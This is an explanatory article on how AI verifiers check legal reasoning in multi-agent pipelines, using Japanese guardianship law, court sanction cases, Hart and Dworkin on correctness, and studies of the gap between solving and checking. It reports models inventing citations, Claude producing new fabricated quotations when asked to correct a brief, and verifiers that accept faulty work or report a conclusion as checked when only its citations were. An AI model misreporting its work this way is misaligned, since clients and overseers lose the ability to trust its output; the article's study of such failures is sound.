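# How reliably AI verifiers check legal reasoning in multi-agent systems

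## Legal reasoning pipelines and the verifier's job

An AI verifier is a language model, or an ordinary computer program, that judges whether work from another AI system is good enough to use. In law, that work might be an answer to a client's question, a court brief, or a single citation. Developers add verifiers because the models that write legal text make mistakes, which often read like good legal writing. Whether people can rely on the checked output depends on how many mistakes the verifier catches, how much sound work it rejects, and what the system does after a rejection.

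Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they receive. A likely continuation can still be false. A false statement from a model that reads like a true one, such as a citation to a judgment that no court issued, is usually called a hallucination.

Many legal AI systems divide the work among agents. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as a search engine. A pipeline is a fixed arrangement of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The generator is the agent that writes the legal answer, the verifier is the agent or program that judges it, and the gate is the rule that determines what happens next based on the verdict. The verifier is often a language model itself, sometimes the same one as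 the generator with different instructions, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

### One question from retrieval to release

Suppose a woman in Japan is the guardian of her father, who is under adult guardianship. He has bought a week's groceries without asking her, and she writes to a legal advice service to ask whether she can cancel the purchase.

The question is adapted from a test item that *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate legal textual entailment. In that task, a model is given one or more articles of a statute and a statement about a situation, and must answer whether the statement follows from the articles. The correct answer here is "No".

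The rule is Article 9 of the Japanese Civil Code, which concerns adult wards. A family court has placed these people under guardianship because a mental disorder or disability leaves them constantly unable to appreciate their own situation. A ward's contracts are voidable, meaning that they stand until someone with the right to cancel them does so. The article exempts "the purchase of daily necessities" and other acts of day-to-day life, according to Japanese Law Translation's English translation, *Civil Code (Part I, Part II and Part III)*. Groceries are daily necessities, so the purchase stands.

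In a pipeline, a retrieval agent turns the daughter's message into a search and fetches Article 9, along with any neighbouring articles that look relevant. The generator drafts an answer from the message and the articles. Developers often instruct it to follow the four steps that law students learn as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Here the issue is whether a guardian can cancel this purchase, the rule is Article 9 with its exception, the application is the finding that groceries are daily necessities, and the conclusion is that the guardian cannot cancel. The verifier then reads the message, the articles and the draft, and returns a verdict, preferably with a reason. If the verdict is favourable, the gate releases the answer to the daughter.

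Retrieval helps because a model given the text of Article 9 doesn't have to reconstruct it from training, but the check is still necessary. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve real sources. Those rates describe an earlier generation of tools.

### Five things a verifier may check

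A verdict of "acceptable" can rest on five separate judgments, and a draft can pass four of them and fail the other.

The facts in the daughter's message have to be complete and consistent. Article 9 applies only if a family court has opened a guardianship, so a daughter who looks after a father with dementia without any court decision cannot rely on it. If the father had bought a car, the verifier should also check what he told the dealer, because Article 21 rules out cancellation when a ward used deception to pass as someone with full legal capacity. His mental capacity at the time also matters, because under Article 3-2 a contract is void from the start if the person lacked mental capacity when making it. A generator can write a fluent answer even if the message omits all these facts, and comparing the draft with Article 9 will not reveal that they are missing from the message.

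Checking that a cited source exists is more mechanical. The Code runs from Article 9 straight to Article 10, so a draft that relied on an "Article 9-2" would fail at once. But the check needs a record outside the model that wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated those too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents.

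A source can exist and still not support the claim attached to it. For example, a draft might cite Article 9 for the claim that a guardian can cancel a ward's purchases. The article exists, and its first half does make a ward's contracts voidable, but the draft omits the exception that decides the daughter's case. Grounding means that a cited source both exists and supports the claim.

Comparing words is a poor way to test for support. In the English text that Nguyen and colleagues print, a ward's act "is voidable", while in the official version quoted above it "may be revoked". Both phrases translate the same Japanese, so a program requiring an exact match would reject a faithful quotation.

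Verifiers can also miss that a law has changed. In June 2026 Japan's parliament passed an overhaul of adult guardianship, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. A single system of court-ordered assistance will replace guardianship within two and a half years of promulgation, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *民法等の一部を改正する法律（令和８年法律第４５号）* (2026). Slides from the ministry, *改正後の補助に係る各審判を適切に選択・利用可能とするための対応* (2026), show that Article 9 will still exist but will contain a provision of the new assistance system. Once the change takes effect, a verifier that only checks whether Article 9 exists will miss that its content is different.

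Deciding whether the rule fits the facts is harder, because Article 9 doesn't list daily necessities or set a price limit. Rice and soap clearly qualify, but deciding whether a hearing aid or a two-year phone contract does takes some argument beyond correctly quoting the right article.

Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the premises. A draft might quote Article 9 in full, classify groceries as daily necessities, and then advise the daughter to cancel. Every premise is correct, but the answer contradicts them, and a careful reader could catch the error without legal training.

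Lawyers who check AI output by hand sort its mistakes in a similar way. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project, separates invented cases, real cases that do not support the point, cases that a later court has overturned, and arguments that hurt the client. A lookup tool can find an invented case, but finding a misstated one requires reading it carefully. An argument that hurts the client can pass all five checks. If a brief concedes a point unnecessarily, each sentence may still be accurate and properly sourced, and only someone who knows the client and the case is likely to object.

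### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can go wrong by accepting a faulty answer or by rejecting a sound one. In an invented example, a pipeline produces 100 answers, and lawyers later review them and find 20 faulty and 80 sound.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| All answers | 77 | 23 | 100 |

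The detection rate is the share of faulty answers that the verifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false pass rate is the share of faulty answers that it accepts, here 5 of 20, or 25%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

The daughter sees only the answers the gate releases, so what matters to her is the share of those that are faulty, which none of these rates quite measures. Of the 77 released answers, 5 are faulty, or about 6.5%. That share depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. With a worse generator that got 40 answers in 100 wrong, the same verifier, with the same three rates, would accept 64 answers, 10 of them faulty, so almost one released answer in six would be wrong.

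A detection rate also proves little by itself, because a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect one. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025) report an experiment that came close to this extreme in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*. They wrote 200 test cases about companies using personal data and had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, judge each against Article 16 of Japan's privacy act. With some exceptions, the article forbids a company to use personal data beyond its stated purpose without consent. They compared a single agent with a system in which three agents separately analysed the law, the business context and the privacy risk, and a coordinator combined their analyses into a verdict.

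Both versions caught all 50 clear violations. The single agent accepted only 16% of the 50 clearly lawful cases, while the team of agents accepted 90%. The team took almost seven times as long per case and did no better than the single agent on ambiguous cases. GPT-3.5-turbo is too old for these percentages to describe current systems. Still, a buyer who saw only the detection rate on clear violations could not have told a usable verifier from one that blocked most lawful cases.

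### What the gate does with a verdict

The gate can release the answer, abstain, or send the draft back to the generator for revision, usually with the verifier's objection attached. Abstaining means withholding the answer, perhaps with a note that a human lawyer should take over.

The sensible response depends on the fault. If the daughter never mentioned whether a court had appointed her, another draft from the same facts will be no better, so the system should abstain or ask her. If the draft left out the exception for daily necessities, revision is reasonable, since the system already has the text needed to repair it. But the revised draft is unchecked, so it has to go through the verifier again. The developer also has to limit the number of rounds, after which the gate abstains.

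A lawyer in Louisiana skipped that second check in 2026. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case, the plaintiff's lawyer used Claude to write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff," Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. wrote in the sanctions order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

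The clerk had done the verifier's job well enough to stop the first draft. The lawyer, acting as the gate, sent it back for revision. Claude's second version was a miscorrection, a revision after a flag that yields another wrong answer. The lawyer released it because he assumed the revision had fixed the draft. Edwards held that federal procedural rules require lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, whatever software they use. He still granted part of the motion, so the false quotations had not made the whole request legally wrong.

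Many other courts have dealt with filings like this one. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps the *AI Hallucination Cases* database, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

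New hallucination cases seem to be getting less frequent. For 2026, Charlotin counts 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall. In an earlier opinion, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had cited his database for the view that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Some of the decline may disappear as more cases are counted, because Charlotin has apparently kept adding older ones. The 2026 quarters total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025.

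Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge after an order from his court cited a non-existent appellate decision and included invented passages of legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool, as the law firm Dechert recounts in *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

Charlotin's total cannot serve as an error rate for legal AI, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI in the same period. The total also omits errors that nobody noticed, since with few exceptions he includes a case only where a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Judges and opponents can discover an invented case name fairly easily, but they are much more likely to miss a real case cited for something it does not establish.

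## What makes a legal conclusion correct

We can count faulty and sound answers only if someone can tell which are which. That is easy with the groceries and Article 9. It is harder when the law is unclear, or when nobody has found the court decision that changes the answer. Legal philosophers disagree about whether every legal question has a correct answer.

### Proofs and defeasible conclusions

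A mathematical proof written out in full is the easiest kind of reasoning to check. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference, so a person or a small computer program can test every step. The checker doesn't need to know how the author found the proof, which may have taken years. If every step passes, the theorem follows from its axioms, and adding premises later can't change that. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic.

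A legal conclusion often stops following when premises are added. Suppose a man under guardianship buys something. His guardian can cancel the purchase under the first half of Article 9. If he bought groceries, the guardian can't cancel it, because there is an exception for daily necessities. If he also lacked mental capacity when he paid, then on the wording of Article 3-2 there is no valid purchase to cancel. Each answer was reasonable on the facts known at that point.

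A conclusion is defeasible if it holds on the present premises but further facts or authorities can defeat it. *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Loui, 1995) credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with bringing the term into technical use in his essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". Loui reports that critics attacked much of the essay but found defeasibility its most agreeable part.

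Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, explains why exceptions don't make rules worthless. For example, someone may break a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill. Nobody can list every excuse in advance, yet people still have to keep their promises. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he writes. A verifier can therefore apply a rule even though it can't check every possible exception against a complete list.

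How much this matters depends on the area of law. Hart points out that the exceptions to the ban on killing are few and fairly simple to state. It is much harder to predict what the duty to take reasonable care requires. For example, a driver should normally stop, look and listen where there is traffic, but perhaps not if a passenger is bleeding to death.

### Open texture

The words of a rule may not settle whether it covers a case, even when all the facts and authorities are known. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra.

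Hart says that rules have an "open texture", meaning that however smoothly they work in ordinary cases, at some point it becomes indeterminate how they apply. He gives two connected reasons. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park prefer quiet to cars, but they may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

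Principles of interpretation narrow the gap but don't close it, because they are also general rules that need interpreting. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) gives the maxim that courts should read exceptions narrowly, which is open to question if the exception protects a weaker party. Applied to Article 9, the maxim suggests that a two-year phone contract is not a daily necessity. But a lawyer could reply that the exception exists partly so that wards can run their own daily lives, and that a narrow reading would defeat that purpose.

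This limits what a purely logical check can establish. Hart argued that an argument in the penumbra can be sound without being logically conclusive. A verifier that accepted only strict deductions would reject such arguments, even good ones. The generator could also pass the check by adding the premise "a phone contract is a daily necessity", which would make the deduction valid but leave the whole dispute in the premise.

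Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that Hart had conceded too little. The best-known part of his reply is about citizens who want to place a fully working military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it seems to belong to the core. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller's point was that nobody can know whether the ban applies without asking what it is for. Fuller also objected that judges usually interpret whole sentences or pages, and seldom a single word.

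If Fuller is right, matching words to facts can fail even where a mechanical check looks safest. This may do little harm in practice, because the ban's purpose and wording give the same answer for almost every car someone tries to drive into a park. But a verifier given only the wording can't recognise an exception like the truck.

### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

For Hart, a judge who decides a case in the penumbra makes a choice. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because the judge asks whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in relevant respects. As Raz (1993) summarises Hart's position in *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, the rules limit and guide the judge's discretion but don't make only one outcome legally acceptable. Hart wrote that "there is no answer—only answers" to questions such as whether the British Parliament can bind its successors by changing the procedure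 for future laws.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected that conclusion. In *No Right Answer*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is split over whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer anyway.

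Dworkin's argument starts from concepts such as a valid contract, liability and crime. A judge has at least a provisional duty to enforce a valid contract and to refuse to enforce one that isn't valid. Lawyers talk as if every contract must be one or the other. One objection is that there is a third category between them, as middle age lies between youth and old age. Dworkin replies that a legal system could create "inchoate" contracts, which judges might enforce or not as they saw fit, but that lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain negation of "valid". Another objection is that in a borderline case it is true neither that the contract is valid nor that it isn't, as when a man is just on the edge of middle age. Dworkin thinks such cases are possible but so rare in a mature legal system as to be exotic.

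Dworkin adds that disagreement doesn't show that a legal question has no right answer. Historians are unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but he either did or he didn't. The comparison shows only that a question can have a right answer even when people are unsure what it is. Richard's guilt depends on a past event, and Hart's side disputes that anything comparable settles the status of Tom's contract.

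*Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) describes how a judge should look for the answer to a legal question. Suppose a careless driver injures someone, and a relative who saw the accident claims for emotional harm. The judge looks for a principle that fits past decisions reasonably well and shows them in their best moral light. Two conscientious judges can still reach different results, because they disagree about how much fit is enough or about what drivers and pedestrians owe each other. Real judges can justify only part of the legal system this way, since a complete justification would take the superhuman powers of a mythical judge whom Dworkin calls Hercules.

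Hart later conceded that it was "a serious mistake" not to have stressed the "non-conclusive force" of legal principles, in a passage that Shapiro quotes in a guide to the debate. A principle can count in favour of a result without settling it, so a verifier can't treat principles as pass-or-fail tests for a draft.

On Hart's view, a verifier can be plainly right or wrong about cases in a rule's core, where the rule's meaning is settled. In the penumbra, where the meaning is unsettled, it can still reject an answer that the rule doesn't allow, or a draft that presents an open question as settled. But it shouldn't reject a well-argued answer just because another answer is also defensible.

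On Dworkin's view, if one verifier accepts Tom's contract as valid and another rejects it, at least one is almost certainly mistaken. But no short procedure can determine which, because a verifier would have to weigh fit and political morality, as the judge does, and its verdict would be another legal opinion.

The disagreement between Hart and Dworkin also affects how people should test verifiers. Suppose a test has a hard question with one recorded answer, and a verifier accepts the opposite answer. Counting that as an error may be unfair on Hart's view but fair on Dworkin's, though whoever wrote the answer key would then need a legal argument for the recorded answer. Disagreement among human graders doesn't show which philosopher is right, since both expect it in hard cases.

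### Three standards of correctness

When developers tell a verifier to check whether a legal conclusion is "correct", they may mean that a court would decide the case that way, that the conclusion is sound under accepted doctrine, or that the cited materials support it. Accepted doctrine means the statutes, precedents and methods of interpretation that lawyers in the relevant legal system treat as authoritative.

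A conclusion can be correct under one of these standards and wrong under another. Suppose the father under guardianship bought a car after deceiving the dealer into believing he had full legal capacity. A draft answer to his daughter states that she can cancel the purchase and cites Article 9. The cited material supports this, because her father is a ward and a car is not a daily necessity. Under accepted doctrine the conclusion is wrong, because Article 21 rules out cancellation after such a deception. If the trial judge overlooks Article 21 and the dealer doesn't appeal, the daughter will win anyway, and the draft will have predicted the judgment correctly.

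A draft can also reach the right conclusion but cite the wrong law. For example, it might cite Article 21 when telling the daughter that she can't cancel the groceries. A court would agree that she can't, but Article 21 is about deception and doesn't support that conclusion.

Some legal theorists would deny that a final judgment can be mistaken, because they think the law is whatever the courts say it is. Hart answers by comparing a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, even if he records a run when the batsman never moved, but he is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever he chooses, the players would be playing a different game, in which he could never make a mistake.

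The right standard depends on who needs the answer. A client deciding whether to sue mostly wants to know what the court will do, and Hart accepts that when the law leaves a question open, a guarded prediction is often all a lawyer can usefully offer. A judge can't use that standard, because predicting her own decision doesn't give her a reason to decide that way.

Predictions also depend on what the parties can prove. If the dealer has no evidence of the father's deception, the court may have to proceed as if it hadn't happened. A pipeline's gate can abstain when the evidence is weak, but Linna and Linna stress that judges must still decide the case, and that rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses.

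### Supporting and contrary authority

A verifier can check whether Article 9 supports a claim by reading that article. It may still have to interpret the text, but the amount to read is fixed. The verifier must also confirm that no other article, later amendment or court decision defeats the claim, which it can't do by reading any single document.

Linna and Linna describe many ways a faithful citation can mislead. A constitution or treaty may override the cited statute. A consumer protection act may displace a general law on sales, but only if the buyer counts as a consumer. The text may have changed since the events in question, and transitional provisions may keep the old version in force for some cases. A government bill may explain a provision's purpose clearly, but parliament may have then amended the provision, and a committee report may have replaced that explanation. A sentence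 quoted from a precedent may be an incidental remark that binds nobody, and courts don't label such remarks.

It is also hard to check whether a precedent applies, because a later court can distinguish it by finding a legally relevant difference between the old case and the new one. Hart says that nobody can list all such differences. Dworkin disagrees with Hart about whether legal questions always have right answers, but he similarly says that a judge can always usefully ask whether a wider study would have changed the conclusion. Under either theory, a verifier has no point at which its search is complete.

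Better tools can shorten the search. A citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a given case, can quickly turn up many reversals and criticisms, but it won't list a contrary decision that doesn't cite the case. Linna and Linna also describe retrieval systems that index each version of a law by date and rank sources by authority. They warn that the most common retrieval methods select documents by similarity of meaning rather than legal similarity, so they may overlook relevant ones.

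A search that finds no conflicting authority is still evidence that a conclusion is correct. Suppose that 10 conclusions in 100 conflict with an authority that the draft doesn't mention, and a verifier's search exposes 8 of the 10 with no false alarms. Of the 92 conclusions that pass, 2 are wrong, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%. But to calculate the new risk, the developer must know how often the search finds conflicting authorities, which requires some other way of finding the ones it missed.

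Rejections are easier to justify than acceptances. A verifier that rejects the advice about the car can cite Article 21, which a lawyer can then check, but one that accepts a conclusion can only show which sources it searched. Even a rejection can be wrong, since a higher court may have overruled the decision it relies on or a legislature may have repealed the statute.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

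People often defend AI verifiers by arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is plausible for supporting authority. A drafter has to find the relevant article among the more than one thousand in Japan's Civil Code, while the checker only has to read that article and compare it with the draft, provided that the pipeline supplies the full text in the right version.

Most of that advantage disappears when the checker has to look for contrary authority. It has to search the same body of law as the drafter, including the parts the drafter ignored, and may do more work than the drafter did. Many pipelines could skip this search without anyone noticing. If the retrieval agent fetches only Article 9 and the verifier sees nothing else, the verifier can't discover the problem with the car. It may report that the conclusion is correct when it has checked only that the cited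 article supports it.

Verification also saves less work when the conclusion depends on applying an open-textured term. To check whether a phone contract is a daily necessity, the verifier has to weigh much the same considerations as the generator. Linna and Linna argue that dividing the work among agents won't solve this for terms such as "reasonable", because nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. They argue from the nature of judicial reasoning and ran no tests, so experiments are needed to show how well language models apply such terms in practice. Even when checking is no easier than generating, the verifier may notice a consideration that the generator missed.

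Developers can make part of the open-ended task checkable by narrowing the claim. A verifier can't fully confirm that no contrary authority exists, but it can read a finite list to confirm that no decision in a particular database that cites the case had overruled it by 1 December. A lawyer then has to judge whether the database and the search were wide enough for the client's question.

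## Whether solving and checking are separate abilities

A pipeline that uses one model as both generator and verifier relies on the model doing something different when it checks. If the model overlooks Article 21 both when drafting the advice about the car and when reviewing it, the second call adds cost without catching the error. Most research on how far solving and checking are separate abilities has been in mathematics and general knowledge. In law, a detailed 2026 experiment used US tax cases.

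### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them, on the same problems. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it for a model that checks its own answers:

Δ = U_SV − U_G

Here U_G is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and U_SV is the share of its own answers on which it gives the right verdict. If one model had both produced and checked the 80 sound and 20 faulty answers in the invented pipeline, its U_G would be 80%. It accepted 72 of the sound answers and rejected 15 of the faulty ones, so its U_SV would be 87% and the gap would be 7 percentage points.

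Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, instead measure how much the verdicts improve the output. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is the average score, which for right-or-wrong questions is simply accuracy. In the same example, 72 of the 77 accepted answers are sound, so filtering raises accuracy from 80% to about 93.5%, a gap of 13.5 points. This version ignores the eight sound answers that the verifier threw away, while the first version counts them as mistakes. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. If all 100 answers were attempts at one question, the relative gap would be about two thirds, since the verifier gained 13.5 of a possible 20 points.

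A yes-or-no verdict is also much easier to get right by luck than a free answer. A coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, but a random guess will almost never produce the exact tax that someone owes. If most of the answers under review are sound, accepting all of them does even better than the coin. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the better constant strategy from the verifier's accuracy:

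U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of wrong answers among those the verifier sees. If a tenth are wrong, the verifier has to be right more than 90% of the time to beat one that accepts everything.

Lenient judges can look accurate while missing most errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on faulty Python programs from high schools. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If 90% of the feedback were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 89% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time.

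The choice of baseline can even change which ability looks stronger. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. In raw accuracy, checking is 34 points higher than answering. But guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right and almost none of the scores, so checking is 34 points above chance and answering is about 50 points above. If each gain is measured as a share of the largest possible gain over chance, checking is ahead again, at 68% to about 50%. A claim that a model checks better than it solves should therefore state the baseline.

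### What would count as separation

A model that checks answers more accurately than it solves problems doesn't necessarily have a separate ability to check. Checking may be an easier task that uses the same knowledge, as when a lawyer can't recall the number of an article but can pick it out of a list. The higher accuracy still shows that a verifier could be useful.

Comparing solving and checking on individual questions gives a stronger test. If checking depends on solving, a model should judge answers much better on the questions it can solve itself. A weak correlation between solving and judging the same questions would suggest that they draw partly on different abilities. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients have the same value on yes-or-no data like this, so reporting all of them adds no evidence.

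Researchers can also keep the model and the material fixed and change only the task. If a model ignores a problem while solving but reports it when asked to check, it was already capable of detecting the problem. Its behaviour differs between the tasks, though both may rely on the same ability. A developer can exploit that difference by adding a second call that asks the model to check.

### Contradictory facts in tax cases

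*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used this last approach. The researchers took 91 short cases from SARA, a test set on US federal income tax that gives the correct tax for each case. They made 78 redacted versions by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income. They also made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact about marital status, filing status or dependents. The conflicting sentences came from a fixed table, and the researchers reviewed every case by hand.

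Six models each worked as a solver and as a verifier. The solver received the statute, the case and the question, and had to return a dollar amount, or "null" if the facts did not determine the answer. An amount within 10% of the correct tax counted as right. The verifier received the same material in a separate call and had to label the facts as sound, missing something or contradictory, without computing anything.

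In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and married Bob, who had no income, that February. They file separately, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that Alice owes $6,621. When the redacted version mentioned only that Alice "had income", the model correctly returned null. The contradictory version restored her pay and kept the statement that they file separately, but added "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017". US law taxes joint and separate returns differently, so the answer depends on which statement is true. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 again. When the researchers asked it to check the same text, it reported a contradiction and identified the two conflicting statements.

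The four models that solved most of the clean cases returned the clean-case answer on 63% to 76% of the contradictory inputs, but flagged 75% to 83% of those inputs when checking them.

| Model | Clean cases solved | Contradictory cases: returned clean-case answer | Contradictory cases: solver abstained | Contradictory cases: verifier flagged conflict | Clean cases: verifier flagged conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
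| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 74.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 76.2% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 7.4% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

The low rates of false flags are evidence against random guessing, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random would flag a third of the clean cases as well as a third of the contradictions.

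GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have solved so few clean cases because they answered without step-by-step reasoning, in a required format that left little room to work through the arithmetic. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the same share of contradictions as GPT-5 mini, which solved more than five times as many clean cases, so a model can apparently notice that two sentences conflict without working out the tax.

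The solvers were more likely to abstain when a fact was missing, doing so on 27% to 92% of the redacted cases. They almost never returned the clean-case answer, but this is limited evidence because a model can hardly arrive at $6,621 without knowing Alice's income. Some models gave unsupported answers instead of abstaining. Qwen3.7-Plus, for example, returned a tax of exactly $0 on 47% of the redacted cases.

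### The gate and its cost

Sadowski and Chudziak used the verdicts as a gate, which replaces the solver's answer with an abstention if the verifier reports a contradiction and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 71% and 83% across the six models. Among the four accurate solvers, the share of contradictory cases that still received the clean-case answer fell to between 11% and 15%.

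The gate also blocked some correct answers. It lowered accuracy on clean cases by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 4.0 points for Kimi K2.5, but by almost nothing for the other models. How much this matters depends on how often clients contradict themselves. If 50 of every 1,000 cases contained a contradiction, GPT-5 mini's verifier would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 52 consistent cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 40 and, at the rate in this experiment, flag no consistent cases.

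A second call might help simply because the model gets another try. Sadowski and Chudziak tested this by running each solver three times and treating disagreement between the runs as a warning. For the four accurate models, this caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and flagged 3% to 14% of the clean cases. Asking the model to check caught more contradictions and flagged fewer clean cases. But the comparison was weak because four of the six models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely output almost every time, so their runs were unlikely to differ. The researchers did not try a higher setting.

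### What the tax verifier could not do

The result is harder to interpret because the solver and verifier had different instructions. The verifier had to consider whether the facts were consistent and could answer "contradiction". The solver had to return null if the facts did not determine the tax, but was not told to look for conflicts. If it had been explicitly warned about conflicting facts, it might have caught many of them in a single call. The experiment shows that asking for a check helps, but not whether the check needs a separate call.

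The verifier was much worse at judging whether a case was complete. It labelled 95% to 100% of the redacted cases as missing a fact, but also 80% of the clean ones. Its explanations mentioned itemised deductions, age and blindness, which the cases often leave out and a strict reader might want to know about. It labelled only 17.5% of the clean cases as sound, so a gate that released only cases with that label would have blocked more than four fifths of the clean ones. The contradiction gate works partly because it does not use the missing-fact labels.

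To decide whether a fact is missing, a verifier must first list what the statute requires. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes between judging a supplied item and writing the list of acceptable items, which is a generation task. In its experiments, models that wrote such lists left out acceptable answers. The tax verifier made the opposite mistake and required too much, but it had the same difficulty of supplying the standard itself. A verifier that looks for contrary authority has this difficulty too.

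Defeasible conflicts were also hard. The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status and 78% to 83% of those about marital status, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the apparent misses on dependents may be correct verdicts that the answer key counts as errors. A couple can't file both jointly and separately for the same year, but someone with a child can truthfully claim no dependents, because a child counts only if they meet tests of age, residence and support. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 21 cases of this type.

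Most importantly for legal pipelines, the verifier checked only the inputs, not the solver's conclusion. It could have confirmed that Alice's facts were consistent while the solver applied the wrong tax rate. The test also used one blunt sentence per contradiction, whereas a real client might give two accounts of a separation that conflict only once someone works out the dates. Because the same model solved and verified, it could miss the same conflict in both roles. The verifiers of the four accurate models missed between 17% and 25% of the contradictions.

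### Whether good solvers make good judges

A verifier that reviews conclusions may need more of the knowledge that solving requires. Early evidence suggested that how well a model writes responses is a poor guide to how well it judges them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at producing responses but did worse than people at selecting the right response from several options. Because the comparison is with people, it doesn't show that the models were worse at selecting responses than at writing them.

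When GPT-4 had to select the right summary of a document, its accuracy depended heavily on how the other options were wrong. It was always right when they were off topic, but right only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases. GPT-4 is now old, but the test still illustrates how a verifier can look more reliable than it is when the errors are easy to spot. A legal draft that omits an exception is closer to the subtly wrong summaries.

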